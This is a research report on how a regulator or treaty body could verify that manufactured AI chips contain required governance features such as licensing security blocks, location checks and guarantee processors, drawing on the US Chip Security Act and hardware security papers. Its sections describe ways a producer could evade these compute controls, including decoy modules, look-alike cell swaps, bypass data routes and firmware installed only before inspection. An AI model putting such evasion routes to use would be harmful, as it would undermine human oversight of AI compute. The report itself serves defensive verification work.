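# Checking that manufactured AI chips contain a required governance feature

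## The features that laws and treaties would require, and how an AI chip is made

A governance feature is circuitry or firmware (the low-level software built into a device) that a law or treaty requires in a chip so that someone can check or limit the chip's use. Proposals for AI chips include a check on the chip's location, a license that the chip must hold before it will compute, and a log of what it has computed. Factories ship millions of AI chips, each a sealed package with tens of billions of transistors inside, and a verifier (a regulator, a treaty body or a rival state) has to confirm that the chips contain the required feature. The producer, meaning the designer, the foundry that fabricates the silicon and the firm that packages it, taken together, will claim that they do.

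No verifier is publicly known to have run an inspection of this kind on AI chips. The evidence on whether such an inspection could work comes instead from hardware security research, commercial chip testing, nuclear safeguards and US defense procurement.

### Three kinds of feature

Location checking can run on security hardware that chips already have. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, offers a tool called Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November 2026 the company announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers specialising in AI computing to use the tool, so that US Commerce Department auditors can see which chips a provider holds and where. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-center processors, and the company also plans to visit customer sites after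 delivery.

An open-source program on the customer's server collects readings from the chips, without changing anything on them, and sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. On the two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the tool also provides attestation, a signed statement by the chip about its identity or the firmware it runs. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia did not give a start date for the requirement or explain how audits would verify location, and that the coverage figure does not measure how well the tool stops smuggling.

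A firmware update could also add a licensing requirement to chips. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes a design, delivered entirely by such an update, that disables a chip unless it holds an unused license from a regulator. The chip needs firmware verification, protection against a return to older firmware, and secure memory that keeps its contents without power. Public documentation suggests that Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, has all three.

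The weakness of a firmware lock is that an attacker may need to defeat only one mechanism. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposes putting thousands of small "security blocks" into the silicon itself. Each block works independently:

1. At power-on its usage allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random number and sends it out, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever authorizes use.
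3. The authorizer signs a license that is valid for that number alone.
4. The block checks the signature and raises its allowance by a set amount.
5. Every operation lowers the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops the piece of ordinary logic that it controls.

That logic can be as simple as a switch that routes data left or right, as long as the chip computes incorrectly without it. To run the chip without a license, someone would have to disable most of the blocks while leaving the surrounding circuitry intact.

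Each block consists mostly of a signature-checking circuit with about 9,000 logic gates, which at four transistors a gate comes to just under 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use about 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. These are estimates from published circuit sizes, and Petrie reports no manufactured block, but they give a verifier some idea of how small and scattered the target is. Producers have little commercial reason to add such circuitry unprompted, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) likewise says that licensing in future hardware would probably need a regulatory or treaty mandate.

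The third design uses a separate guarantee processor. Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple proposed it in 2025 under the name flexHEG, for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. An auditable processor sits beside the AI chip and monitors its use, and a tamper-proof enclosure protects both. The verifier can examine the guarantee processor separately, which is easier than finding a small circuit among the AI chip's transistors. The hard part is checking the connection between the two, since even a working guarantee processor accomplishes nothing if the AI chip can bypass it.

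### The US Chip Security Act

The rule closest to becoming law is the US Chip Security Act, a response to the smuggling of AI chips to China. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and a House committee advanced it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). Supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defense bill. Senator Banks's office's *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported in July that the Senate would probably include it, and by November the Senate version did, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Maggie Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported in early December that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent the sponsors needed, had agreed to include the measure in the final package with minimal changes. Congress had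 not yet voted on that package.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the requirements new, untested and potentially unfeasible. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review, as retold by Infobae, that Nvidia's representatives had said in private technical conversations that of course they could do it. He said they never put anything in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account.

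The June 2026 text of the Act does not provide for checking the chips themselves. Under *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered by the bill's Republican co-sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga (2026), the Commerce Department would have to require, within a year of enactment, that every exported AI chip for data centers have a "chip security mechanism". That term is loosely defined. It covers location pings, in which a chip exchanges signals with a trusted server, but also periodic on-site audits at the customer's data center and periodic statements by a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for. An exporter that complied through audits would add nothing to the chip, so there would be no feature in the silicon to inspect.

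To enforce the requirements, Commerce may verify the ownership and location of exported chips, keep a record of them, and demand the information needed for that record from anyone involved in design or manufacture, including essential information about the security mechanisms. This power to demand information is the closest thing in the text to a check on production. Huizenga's text does not provide for sampling chips from a factory, opening them, or comparing them with a design. It also states that nothing in it directs Commerce to mandate location checks that need physical changes to hardware, to require kill switches, or to apply the requirements to a company that fabricates chips without designing them. Commerce must report on how easily someone could tamper with the mechanisms and what tampering at scale would cost, but this involves studying methods, not examining particular chips.

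The version that reached the US Congress in May 2025 was stricter. It would have had the Commerce Department require, within 180 days, that chips be "outfitted with" mechanisms for location verification. A later law may be stricter again. Infobae reports that Foster plans a bill for 2027 that would require each advanced processor to verify a license before connecting. Such a rule would put a feature inside every advanced chip, and a regulator would then need a way to confirm that it was there.

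### From circuit description to finished chip

How chips are made affects where a verifier can inspect and what an inspection can establish. Several companies are usually involved in producing a chip. Nvidia designs its main AI chips, for example, and TSMC, a foundry in Taiwan, manufactures them.

Production starts when the designer's engineers write a **circuit description**, which specifies what the circuit does at each tick of its clock in a language that resembles program code. They buy some blocks of the circuit ready-made from other firms, and Petrie expects security blocks to enter a design in the same way. All chips of a product share one description, so they are identical at this stage, although a designer may keep several versions of the product.

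Software then translates the description into a **netlist**, the list of the circuit's gates and the connections between them. The designer runs this step with tools from a few vendors. These tools often merge circuits that look redundant unless an engineer tells them not to. This matters for Petrie's blocks because he recommends redundant usage counters inside each one. The step can unintentionally remove part of a feature, and every chip will then have the same defect.

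More software places the gates and draws the wires between them. The result is the **layout**, the geometric drawing of every layer of the die (one piece of silicon cut from a wafer). The designer also controls this step, sometimes with a contractor. Petrie advises putting security transistors right next to the logic they guard, and perhaps drawing the same block in several different physical forms. Both measures make tampering harder, but they probably make inspection harder too, since an inspector cannot search for one pattern repeated ten thousand times.

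The designer sends the layout to the foundry, which makes or orders the **mask set**, the patterned plates that print the layers onto silicon. The masks do not exactly match the layout, because mask engineers distort the shapes so that they print correctly. From this stage on, chips with the same name can differ. Designers fix faults by replacing the masks for a few layers, so a foundry can hold more than one mask set for the same product. A verifier who has checked one set still has to learn which chips were made with it.

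Authorization keys complicate this further. Petrie proposes hardwiring the public key used to check licenses into the circuit, so that every die from a mask set carries the same key and nobody can misconfigure it later. Elsewhere he recommends different keys for different batches of chips, to limit the damage if someone steals a key. A producer who followed both recommendations would need at least one different mask for each batch, and the verifier would have several legitimate versions of the chip to compare against.

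The foundry prints the masks' patterns onto **wafers**, silicon discs 300 millimetres across that hold roughly sixty dies of the H100's size. It decides which masks to use on which wafers. Dies made from the same masks are never identical, because line widths and transistor strengths vary slightly by chance and stray particles ruin some circuits.

At **die test**, the foundry or a test contractor touches probes to each die and runs test patterns supplied by the designer. Much of this testing uses the scan chain, which links the chip's storage elements in a line so that a tester can load and read the chip's internal state. Very large dies often have a fault somewhere, and manufacturers usually switch off the faulty section and sell the rest. The full H100 die has 144 compute units, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors, and the product ships with at most 132 of them active. Two legitimate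 H100s can therefore have different parts switched off. If a security block were in one of those parts, both the block and the logic it guards would be physically present but inactive.

In **packaging**, the foundry or a specialist firm joins the processor die to stacks of memory from other manufacturers. The memory supplier may differ between chips of the same model. Petrie suggests placing some security blocks in the logic layer of the memory stacks, where they are harder to reach. The verifier would then also have to check the memory maker's claims. A flexHEG guarantee processor would be added during packaging or later, on the circuit board. The packager or a test house then runs a **final test** on the complete part, using limits that the designer sets, and sorts the parts by speed and power.

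In the last stage, staff at the test site write **per-chip settings and keys** permanently into each chip using fuses or antifuses, tiny switches that can change state only once. These values record the serial number, which sections are off, which test access stays open, and often a secret key for attestation. The designer chooses the values, or at least the rules for them. Firmware is added afterward, and the designer can usually update it long after the sale. Chips differ on purpose at this stage, because a secret key cannot distinguish chips that share it. Two dies with identical circuitry can leave the factory with a feature enabled on one and disabled on the other, and pictures of the masks would not show the difference. Whether the chip with the disabled feature "contains" it is partly a matter of definition.

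Petrie's hardwired key avoids some of this, but several of his alternative blocks do not. One stores a secret key that the authorizer shares, and another stores 10,000 secret bits per block and uses no cryptography. Someone has to write those secrets into each block after fabrication. He proposes these variants so that a flaw in one kind of cryptography does not unlock the whole chip. That is a good reason, but each variant moves part of the feature from the masks to the stage of production where chips differ most.

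### Who checks whom

A regulator can use the law to demand a domestic company's design files and test records, question its staff and impose fines. The company also has a business to lose, so the likely problems are mistakes, shortcuts and occasional undisclosed exceptions for good customers. The regulator has less power over production abroad. A US regulator can put much more pressure on Nvidia than on a foundry in Taiwan, and the requirement in Huizenga's text does not cover foundries that only fabricate chips.

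An importing state that buys from a foreign supplier has the chips and can take apart as many as it will pay for, but it has no design files, and its main leverage is to stop buying. It may want a feature of its own in the chips, such as a usage log for a domestic rule, but it will also worry about what else they contain. Petrie's security goals include that nobody should be able to use the blocks to shut out legitimate users, leak data or alter computations. An importer would want evidence on those points at least as much as on the presence of the feature. The Chip Security Act would increase that worry, since it applies to exported chips and exempts chips inside the United States.

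Under a treaty between rival states, the verifier has only the access that the treaty grants. The producer may be the other state, or a company that answers to it, with control over every step from the circuit description to the last fuse and a say in which chips the inspectors see. Both sides will regard their designs as secrets. Petrie leaves open whether domestic regulators, the parties to an international agreement, or someone else would authorize chip use. His more ambitious threat model includes a state that takes part in design and manufacture. Against a compromised supply chain, he recommends auditing the final design and taking apart and imaging "a statistical sample of manufactured chips", but he does not say how large the sample should be. The main threat he considers is a covert private project with about a billion dollars, which would have to break into chips after they are made,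 whereas a state that builds the chips can leave the feature out.

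## What it means for a chip to contain a feature

A producer can evade a requirement by leaving the feature out, but it can also build the feature and arrange for it to do nothing. Words such as "contain" or "outfitted with" do not separate these cases. A verifier can separate them by splitting the requirement into four claims. For one of Petrie's security blocks, they are:

- **Present**: the circuit is physically on the die. The signature checker, the random number generator and the usage counter are all there, as the reference design (the agreed description with which a manufactured chip is compared) shows them.
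- **Working**: the circuit does what its specification says. The block accepts only valid licenses and keeps its allowance correctly.
- **Connected**: the rest of the chip depends on the circuit. When the allowance reaches zero, the logic that the block guards stops, and the chip cannot compute correctly without that logic.
- **Not bypassed**: nothing lets the chip run without the circuit's permission. No other route through the chip, hidden setting or extra input gets the same work done.

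Each claim includes the ones before it, so a broken block in the chip's main data path counts as present but not as connected. But no claim guarantees the next. A stray particle can ruin one gate in the signature checker, leaving the block present but not working. A block can work while its output leads only to logic that no program needs. And a block can control logic that ordinary programs need, yet a determined user may still avoid it by rewriting a workload to use only routes through the chip that no block controls. Petrie calls this "execution bypass". To counter it, he proposes auditing the physical layout to confirm that several blocks control every computing and data-routing path.

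Even confirming that a chip contains a feature is harder when the feature is firmware. The license check in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* is code, not circuitry, so a picture of the die would show that the chip could run the check, but not that it does. Firmware can also change after an inspection, so a claim about it has to cover a period of time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests several ways to confirm that required firmware stays on a chip. One is an update that makes it infeasible to turn off secure boot, the feature that lets a chip start only with signed firmware. Another is a hardware counter that goes up with every clock cycle the chip runs without the right firmware. The paper also suggests randomly timed queries that the chip must answer quickly, and outside sensors such as electricity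 meters.

### Cases that test the definitions

A decoy is the clearest example of a feature that is present and working but not connected. A designer can take a security module from an open project such as Google's OpenTitan. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) recommends open modules because outsiders can check them for backdoors. But as Baker and colleagues point out, the verifier would also have to confirm that the module is a functional part of the chip and not a decoy. A decoy would match the published design exactly and pass any test of the module alone.

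This affects how much of a chip an inspector can skip. To speed up inspection, the same report suggests scanning only certain components, such as a known security module. But a scan that stops at the module's edge cannot distinguish a real module from a decoy. The inspector would also have to trace the module's outputs to the logic they control and establish that the chip needs that logic.

A per-chip setting can also switch off a correct circuit, so a chip can be sold with the circuit present but the feature not working. Baker and colleagues count turning off an optional secure boot as a form of tampering. They note that hardware often makes secure boot optional, and that vendors who tried to remove the option by firmware update left exploitable vulnerabilities. The four claims therefore have to apply to each chip as configured for its customer, not to the chip model in general, and the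 verifier also has to know who can change the setting later.

An inactive security block is a violation only if any of the logic it guards is still active. If the manufacturer has switched off a faulty section that contains both the block and all the logic it guards, there is no violation, because the logic is off too.

A feature might also work only in test mode, the state in which a tester uses the scan chain. The chip would then pass at the test site even though the feature didn't work in the customer's data center, so "working" has to mean working in the mode customers use. Similarly, required firmware might be installed only around the time of an inspection. Shavit notes that a chip's owner might put off installing the required logging firmware until shortly before an inspection, and suggests that chips should attest to the update at an earlier date.

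The hardest case is a feature that someone has altered slightly. Chips consist largely of standard cells, which are small predesigned circuits such as a single logic gate. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) describes pairs of cells that do opposite things but look the same in electron-microscope images of the back of the die. A security block with one such swap could match the reference design in every such image and still give the wrong answer.

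An alteration may also weaken a feature without breaking it. Petrie's block draws a random 128-bit number, and he puts the chance that it matches a number for which a license already exists at about 1 in 10^25, assuming 36 trillion earlier licenses. If the generator could produce only 32 bits' worth of different numbers, or about 4.3 billion, the same assumption would give the owner an average of more than 8,000 old licenses to reuse for each number. The block would still accept valid licenses and reject forged ones, so it would pass any test that checked only for that. Petrie says that the integrity of random number generators can be difficult to verify, and he proposes adding some blocks that do without one. A useful specification has to state how strong the feature is as well as how it behaves. Comparing chips with the reference design will not reveal a weakness that is already in that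 design.

A chip can satisfy all four claims and still fail to serve the rule's purpose. Someone who steals the authorizer's private key can sign unlimited licenses, and every security block will correctly accept them. Scher and Thiergart (2024) similarly warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that anyone who extracts a chip's private key can fake its location. This can happen even when the location circuit is intact and working. Inspecting production cannot settle these problems, because they depend on how the authorizer guards its keys and how well the chip resists tampering after the sale.

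### Looking for a known circuit

Most research on hidden changes to chips concerns hardware Trojans, which are deliberate changes to a chip's circuitry. Someone looking for a Trojan does not know whether there is one, where it would be or what it would look like. In *T-TER*, Trippel, Shin and colleagues (2019) describe A2, the stealthiest added Trojan known at the time. It consists of two extra cells, a capacitor and a logic gate, and lets an ordinary program gain control of a processor. The researchers consider it infeasible to inspect every die thoroughly enough to rule out changes of this kind.

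Confirming that a governance feature is present is much easier than finding a hidden Trojan. The verifier knows what the circuit should look like and can require the producer to say where it is. The target is also larger, since one of Petrie's blocks has about 9,000 gates, while the A2 Trojan has two cells. If the block is not where the producer said it would be, the chip fails, whereas a search that finds no Trojan shows only that the instruments detected none in the places searched.

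The verifier may face a stronger opponent than some studies assume. Dorschel and colleagues assume an honest designer and an attacker who can only swap one standard cell for another. They write that no practical defenses are feasible against an essentially unrestricted attacker. Trippel and colleagues also trust every stage of design, and assume that an attacker at the foundry has too little time to rework the whole layout before the customer expects the chips. Neither the trust in designers nor the limits on attackers can safely be assumed when the producer answers to a rival state. Baker and colleagues note that hardware security research often treats the manufacturer as untrusted, and that an untrusted designer adds to the work. The verifier then has to check both that the claimed design is free of backdoors and that the chips match it. Shavit raises the same problem for firmware, since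 a chipmaker and a chip's owner could jointly write firmware that can turn off its own logging.

### Proving that nothing goes around the feature

Claiming that a feature is "not bypassed" means claiming that no bypass exists, which seems to bring back the Trojan hunter's problem. A bypass could be as small as A2 and could sit anywhere on the die, so to rule one out, an inspector would have to examine the whole die in fine detail and understand what every part does. Nobody can feasibly do that for a modern chip. By this argument, inspecting finished chips could show that the feature is there, but never that the chip cannot run without it.

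I think the conclusion is partly right, but each premise needs qualifying.

A bypass is easier to find when it requires more changes to the chip. A2 needs only two cells because one change to a processor's privilege settings gives an attacker control of the whole machine. Petrie's design is meant to have no such single point, since an attacker would have to defeat most of several thousand independent blocks. If that took 5,000 separate changes scattered at random across the die, an inspector who examined a random 0.1% of the die's area would come across at least one of them with a probability of 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99%. The inspector would also have to recognize the change on sight, which the look-alike cells put in doubt. And if the blocks share a part that one change could override, the same inspection would come across that change only 0.1% of the time.

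An inspector looking for a bypass could concentrate on the security block and its immediate surroundings. According to Trippel and colleagues, every documented Trojan that an attacker can control has to run a wire to a security-critical wire, or right next to one. Only part of most designs is security-critical, so they propose surrounding the wires in that part with guard wires that reveal tampering. In 2019 they knew of no stealthy, controllable Trojan that worked by substituting parts instead of adding them. Dorschel and colleagues have since designed one, a backdoor that relies on swapped cells in a small open-source processor, so an inspector cannot count on finding an extra wire. A swapped cell still has to be somewhere in the logic that affects the protected function.

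The more serious gap is that a producer could include a second route for the same data that bypasses the security block, leaving every wire in and around the block exactly as specified. A small, well-connected block therefore limits how much of the chip an inspector has to understand in detail, but the inspector still has to trace every route to show that each one passes through a block.

However, reviewers can trace the routes once, in the netlist, instead of on each chip. Inspectors can then check whether sampled chips match the approved design, which is a much more mechanical job than working out what an unknown die does. Trippel and colleagues judged it infeasible to inspect every die, but a verifier who needs only a sample can devote far more resources to each one. The review is still a large task, since mathematical proofs about hardware take a lot of labor and, as Baker and colleagues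 say, are hard to apply to complex designs. The producer would also have to disclose the whole design, or at least every route that data can take.

Some designs make a feature's presence easier to check by placing it at the chip's boundary. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose an "interlock", a version of flexHEG in which the guarantee processor sits directly in the AI chip's data path, for example in place of its network controller. The verifier then doesn't need to trust what happens inside the AI chip, but must confirm that data has no other way in or out. An inspector can count external connections much more easily than internal wires. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that a feature spread deep inside the chip is harder for an attacker to disable, but also harder for outsiders to audit. But Baker and colleagues think that tapping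 an individual chip's links to its memory and to other chips would be very difficult, because the memory shares a package with the processor and some of the links are proprietary. Tapping the connections between servers is easier but reveals less.

A rule could also allow bypasses that deliver little performance. Petrie aims to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more, and a bypass that left each chip running at 1% of its speed would hardly threaten that aim. The verifier could then accept a claim that no bypass delivers more than a stated share of the chip's performance. Other rules cannot allow any working bypass. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that an attacker who wants to extract a powerful model from a controlled system may need to compromise only one device.

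Another approach is to tolerate Trojans instead of trying to prove that a chip has none. Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues (2017), in *A Touch of Evil*, call existing methods of detecting and preventing Trojans brittle, and describe an arms race that seems to favor attackers. They built a cryptographic device from 120 commercial security chips that share each secret among them, so that the secret stays safe as long as one chip in the group is uncompromised. If each of three suppliers independently had a 10% chance of being compromised, the chance that all three were compromised would be 0.1%. Aarne and Petrie similarly suggest that rival blocs each build their own guarantee processor, with the device locking if the two give different answers. Both sides would still need to trust the enclosure around the mechanism that compares the answers. Duplication also protects only the checking hardware,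 so the AI chip might still be able to get around both processors.

### Which evidence bears on which claim

No single kind of evidence covers all four claims, and proposals for overseeing production combine several. Aarne and Petrie propose that a party other than the manufacturer test every guarantee processor. A small random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand, would then undergo long tests with unexpected inputs and a check that the device disables itself when someone tampers with it. Some of these devices would also be imaged in detail and compared with the expected design. The tests mainly show whether the feature works, and the imaging mainly shows whether it is present.

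Evidence that a chip produces about itself needs particular care. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) notes that a manufacturer can alter any on-chip circuitry meant to detect Trojans so that it misses them. Baker and colleagues make the same point about secure boot, where firmware in effect verifies itself, and suggest physically scanning the memory that holds the first code the chip runs.

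| Evidence | Present | Working | Connected | Not bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the reference design | Shows what should be there | Strong for the design, not for any chip | Strong for the design, not for any chip | The main source of evidence, if reviewers see every route |
| Taking apart and imaging sampled chips | Strong for circuitry, weak for firmware | Partial: look-alike cells and per-chip settings can escape notice | Good, if the images cover the wiring beyond the block | Only if the whole die matches a reviewed design |
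| Test responses | Indirect | Strong for the modes and inputs tested | Good, if useful work stops when the feature refuses permission | Weak: tests try only the routes that testers think of |
| Power, timing and electromagnetic measurements | Can reveal a large omission | Weak | Weak | Weak against a small change |
| Attestation | Useful for firmware, if the hardware is sound | Identifies the firmware, not its quality | None | None |
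| Oversight of the factory | Ties chips to the approved masks and steps | Indirect | Indirect | Only as good as the approved design |

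## The reference design, and checking it before fabrication

The circuit description, netlist, layout and mask data are all versions of a chip's reference design, and an inspector has to know which one to compare the chip with, because they suit different questions. An engineer who wants to know whether a license check follows the law will read the circuit description, where a single line can specify that the allowance drops by one with every operation. An inspector with images of a die needs the layout, since images show shapes. Nobody could work out what the law requires from the shapes alone, so a verifier needs every version and evidence that each one matches the one before it.

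| Version | What it records | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit description | What the circuit does at each clock tick | Reviewers compare it with the legal requirement |
| Netlist | Gates and their connections | Logic equivalence checking against the circuit description |
| Layout | The shapes on every layer | Layout-versus-schematic checking against the netlist |
| Mask data | The shapes that a machine writes onto the masks | Simulated printing, compared with the layout |

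Chip companies already run most of these checks, since fixing a mistake after fabrication takes months and requires new masks. But instead of relying on the producer's reports, a verifier has to run the checks itself or watch someone run them on the files that go to the foundry.

### Linking one version to the next

Logic equivalence checking tests whether two versions of a circuit compute the same thing. The checking program first pairs up the storage elements in the two versions. Only logic gates lie between one storage element and the next, so the program can check each stretch of logic separately. It gives both versions of a stretch the same inputs and compares their outputs with XOR gates, which output 1 only when their two inputs differ. *Validation of Hardware Security and Trust* (2018) describes merging these comparisons into one output with an OR gate. A SAT solver, a program that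 looks for inputs that make a logical formula true, then searches for an input that makes this output 1. If no stretch has such an input, the two versions behave identically.

The circuits "a and (b or c)" and "(a and b) or (a and c)" use different gates but give the same output for all eight combinations of inputs. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, about 3 × 10^38, which is too many to test. A solver can instead reason about the logical formula and prove that two circuits agree on every input. This proof covers only the design files, not any manufactured chip.

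Engineers routinely tell the program to ignore some conditions, such as the mode in which testers use the scan chain. The program will not report differences that appear only under those conditions, so a verifier has to review the exclusions too.

Two equivalent circuits can also differ in ways that matter for security. Petrie's security blocks contain redundant usage counters, which design software may merge. A block with one counter produces the same outputs as a block with three until somebody tampers with it, so the merged version can pass an equivalence check. The verifier has to check the netlist separately for the extra counters.

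Layout-versus-schematic checking tests whether the layout matches the netlist (a schematic is a circuit diagram). The program finds a transistor wherever a gate shape crosses a strip of active silicon in the layout, and it follows the wires from layer to layer. It then builds a netlist from what it found and compares it with the designer's. A missing wire or an extra transistor shows up as a mismatch.

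This check can catch changes that imaging may miss. Dorschel and colleagues studied cells that do opposite things but look the same in images of the back of a die. These cells must differ somewhere in the drawing, so if someone swapped them before the layout was final, the program will find the change.

The check relies on a rule file, normally from the foundry, that defines what counts as a transistor or a connection. A verifier who distrusts the foundry would have to review that file too. The drawing may also be incomplete, because designers sometimes place memory blocks or standard cells as empty outlines that the foundry fills in later. The verifier therefore needs the merged file, which includes those contents, rather than the designer's version.

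These checks start from clean files. Checking a finished die is harder because someone first has to turn images of it into a layout. Baker and colleagues list checking a scanned layout against a circuit description as an open research problem. They say such problems were getting little or no attention in early 2025, largely because chip buyers normally trust the designer to have done this check.

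### Running the design software again

A verifier could also run the same design software as the producer on the circuit description and check whether it produces the same layout. Baker and colleagues name two obstacles. The software may be nondeterministic, meaning it can give different results on the same input, because it gives up repeatability for speed. It also needs a lot of computing power. They quote a 2023 statement by Amazon Web Services, which rents out computers for such work, that modern design workloads use 20,000 to 100,000 cores in parallel on a single design.

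The computing cost is probably the smaller obstacle for a government. At an assumed price of five cents per core-hour, 100,000 cores would cost $3.6 million for 30 days. Nondeterminism is more serious, because if a new layout differs from the old one in a million harmless places, the verifier has no way to spot a harmful difference.

Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues (2025) tried six versions of a commercial layout program and found that results can vary between them. Their paper, *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, reports on a contest in hardening chip layouts. They expected their equivalence checker to be less sensitive to its version, but tested only one. If they are right, checking the producer's result is a better plan than trying to reproduce it.

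Some design software is repeatable. LibreLane, a free, open-source set of chip design tools, aims for "same tools, same flow, same configuration; same result", according to FOSSi Foundation's *A powerful and versatile ASIC infrastructure library*. But open tools have mostly produced much simpler chips than the H100. Gaber (2025), in *Announcing the Release of LibreLane*, traces their recent growth to a 130-nanometer manufacturing process whose design files Google helped to open in 2019. According to Analog IC Tips, the open layout program OpenROAD has contributed to more than 600 chip designs on processes from 180 down to 12 nanometers. The H100 uses a 4-nanometer-class process.

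The largest open designs are also much smaller than AI chips. Sauter, Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from Basilisk*, had to improve the open tools to design a Linux-capable chip with several million gates. At four transistors per gate, the H100's 80 billion transistors would make 20 billion gates, though many of those transistors are used for memory.

However, a single security block of 9,000 gates is small enough to regenerate exactly. A treaty could require the producer to build the governance feature with a repeatable set of tools and place it in the layout as a finished unit. The verifier could then regenerate that unit and rely on equivalence and layout checks for the rest of the chip.

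### When the designer is not trusted

If a producer writes a bypass into the circuit description, the netlist, the layout and the masks will all contain it. Every check described so far will pass, and each finished chip will match its layout. The verifier therefore also has to show that the claimed design is sound.

Much of the research on inspecting chips leaves this problem out. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Kison and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the original layout has no backdoors. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) assumes that everyone except the foundry can be trusted.

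In *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, a draft about secure chips for blockchain systems, Bellemare (2024) distinguishes between trusting that a design is secure and trusting that the manufacturer followed it. Buyers have to do both. Bellemare wants open-source designs to address the first problem and a "proof of fabrication" to address the second. Publishing a design lets outsiders search it for backdoors, but someone still has to do so, and few people can review a chip of this size.

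According to the forum post *If you can't trust then verify*, decades of arms-control talks between the United States and Russia never produced a chip design that both sides could trust, because each feared that the other's spy agency would secretly add something to it. The post is an informal source, but if its account is accurate, the failure is a discouraging precedent for AI processors, especially since the chips would have been the inspectors' own equipment and probably far simpler.

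Scher and Thiergart suggest that international inspectors may need to evaluate designs repeatedly during development, and then confirm that a few randomly chosen chips implement them. Early access would let reviewers question the designers soon after they make decisions, but it would also expose more of the producer's secrets. Reviewers would still have to repeat the main checks on the final files.

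### What a proof about the design can cover

A verifier can look for faults in a design with formal verification, which uses mathematical proof. *Design for Assurance* (2023) applies it to circuit blocks bought from outside suppliers, using ordinary engineering tools. Engineers write assertions about what a block must always do, and the tool searches for a sequence of inputs that breaks one. Engineers then replay any such sequence in simulation to see the hidden behavior. In the paper's experiments, this revealed the inputs that trigger a Trojan. The test Trojans were on FPGAs, chips whose logic the owner can reconfigure, so the owner could then rewire the malicious part. Owners of AI chips mostly can't do that, which is another reason to find faults before fabrication.

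The assertions for one of Petrie's blocks could be short. The allowance must rise only after a valid signature on the current random number, and the guarded logic must stay off when the allowance reaches zero. If the tool proves these assertions, they hold for every sequence of inputs, including ones no tester would think of.

The difficulty grows quickly with the size of the design. A circuit with 300 storage bits has 2^300 possible states, about 2 × 10^90, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Formal tools avoid listing the states one by one, but they still get stuck on large designs and on long multiplications like those in a signature check. Engineers can split the work by first proving that the signature unit matches its mathematical definition, then assuming this while they prove the rest. Baker and colleagues think that progress in AI could make such proofs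 take less work.

A proof covers only the properties the engineers thought to state. If they write no assertion about the random number generator, a block with a weak generator passes. Randomness is also hard to express as a logical formula.

Reviewers could do part of the search for routes around the security blocks by checking only how the chip's parts are connected. They could delete from the netlist every switch that a security block controls, then have a program look for any remaining route from the chip's memory to its arithmetic units. The search time grows roughly in proportion to the number of connections, so this should be practical even for billions of gates.

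Any real chip would still have some routes, such as those used for start-up and testing, and reviewers would have to judge each one by hand. They would also need a proper proof that only the block can open its switches, though this proof would cover a much smaller circuit.

### From the approved layout to the masks

Once reviewers approve a layout, the verifier has to make sure that the foundry works from that file and no other. The producer can commit to the file with a cryptographic hash, a short number that a program computes from the file's contents. With the common function SHA-256 the number has 256 bits whatever the size of the file. In practice any change to the file gives a different number, and nobody knows a way to find two files with the same one. The commitment could work as follows:

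1. The producer freezes the final layout, and both sides compute its hash.
2. Reviewers run the equivalence and layout checks on that exact file.
3. Before the foundry prepares any masks, an inspector computes the hash of the file it received and compares the two.
4. When inspectors later want to compare a sampled die with the layout, the producer hands over the file, and they check its hash again.

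The verifier can keep the hash without keeping the design, which helps with secrecy. But the hash depends on more than the shapes in the layout. GDSII, a widely used layout format, includes modification dates in the file, so saving the layout again can change the hash even if every shape stays the same. The two sides have to agree on a standard way to write the file, and should hash each layer separately so that they can see later which layers a revision changed.

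The hash of the layout will not match a hash of the data that the foundry sends to the mask writer, because mask engineers alter the layout first. Chip features are close in size to the finest detail the optics can resolve, so the printed pattern can look quite different from the mask, as *A Morphological Approach to Inverse Lithography* (2026) explains. The engineers compensate by shifting edges, thickening corners and adding bars too thin to print. They may also divide a dense layer among several masks, and they fill empty areas with dummy metal to keep the wafer flat during polishing.

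Working back from a desired pattern to a mask is hard, partly because the mask writer can make only certain shapes. Each spot on the mask is either exposed or not, and features need a minimum width that depends on the writing beam. Different masks can also print the same pattern, so a verifier can't calculate a single correct mask and look for it. It is easier to simulate what the producer's mask data would print and compare the result with the approved layout.

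Foundries run such simulations themselves, using secret models of their own optics and materials. A verifier with a rougher model would have to allow larger deviations. It would probably still notice a missing connection or an added transistor, but it might miss a wire that someone had made slightly too narrow.

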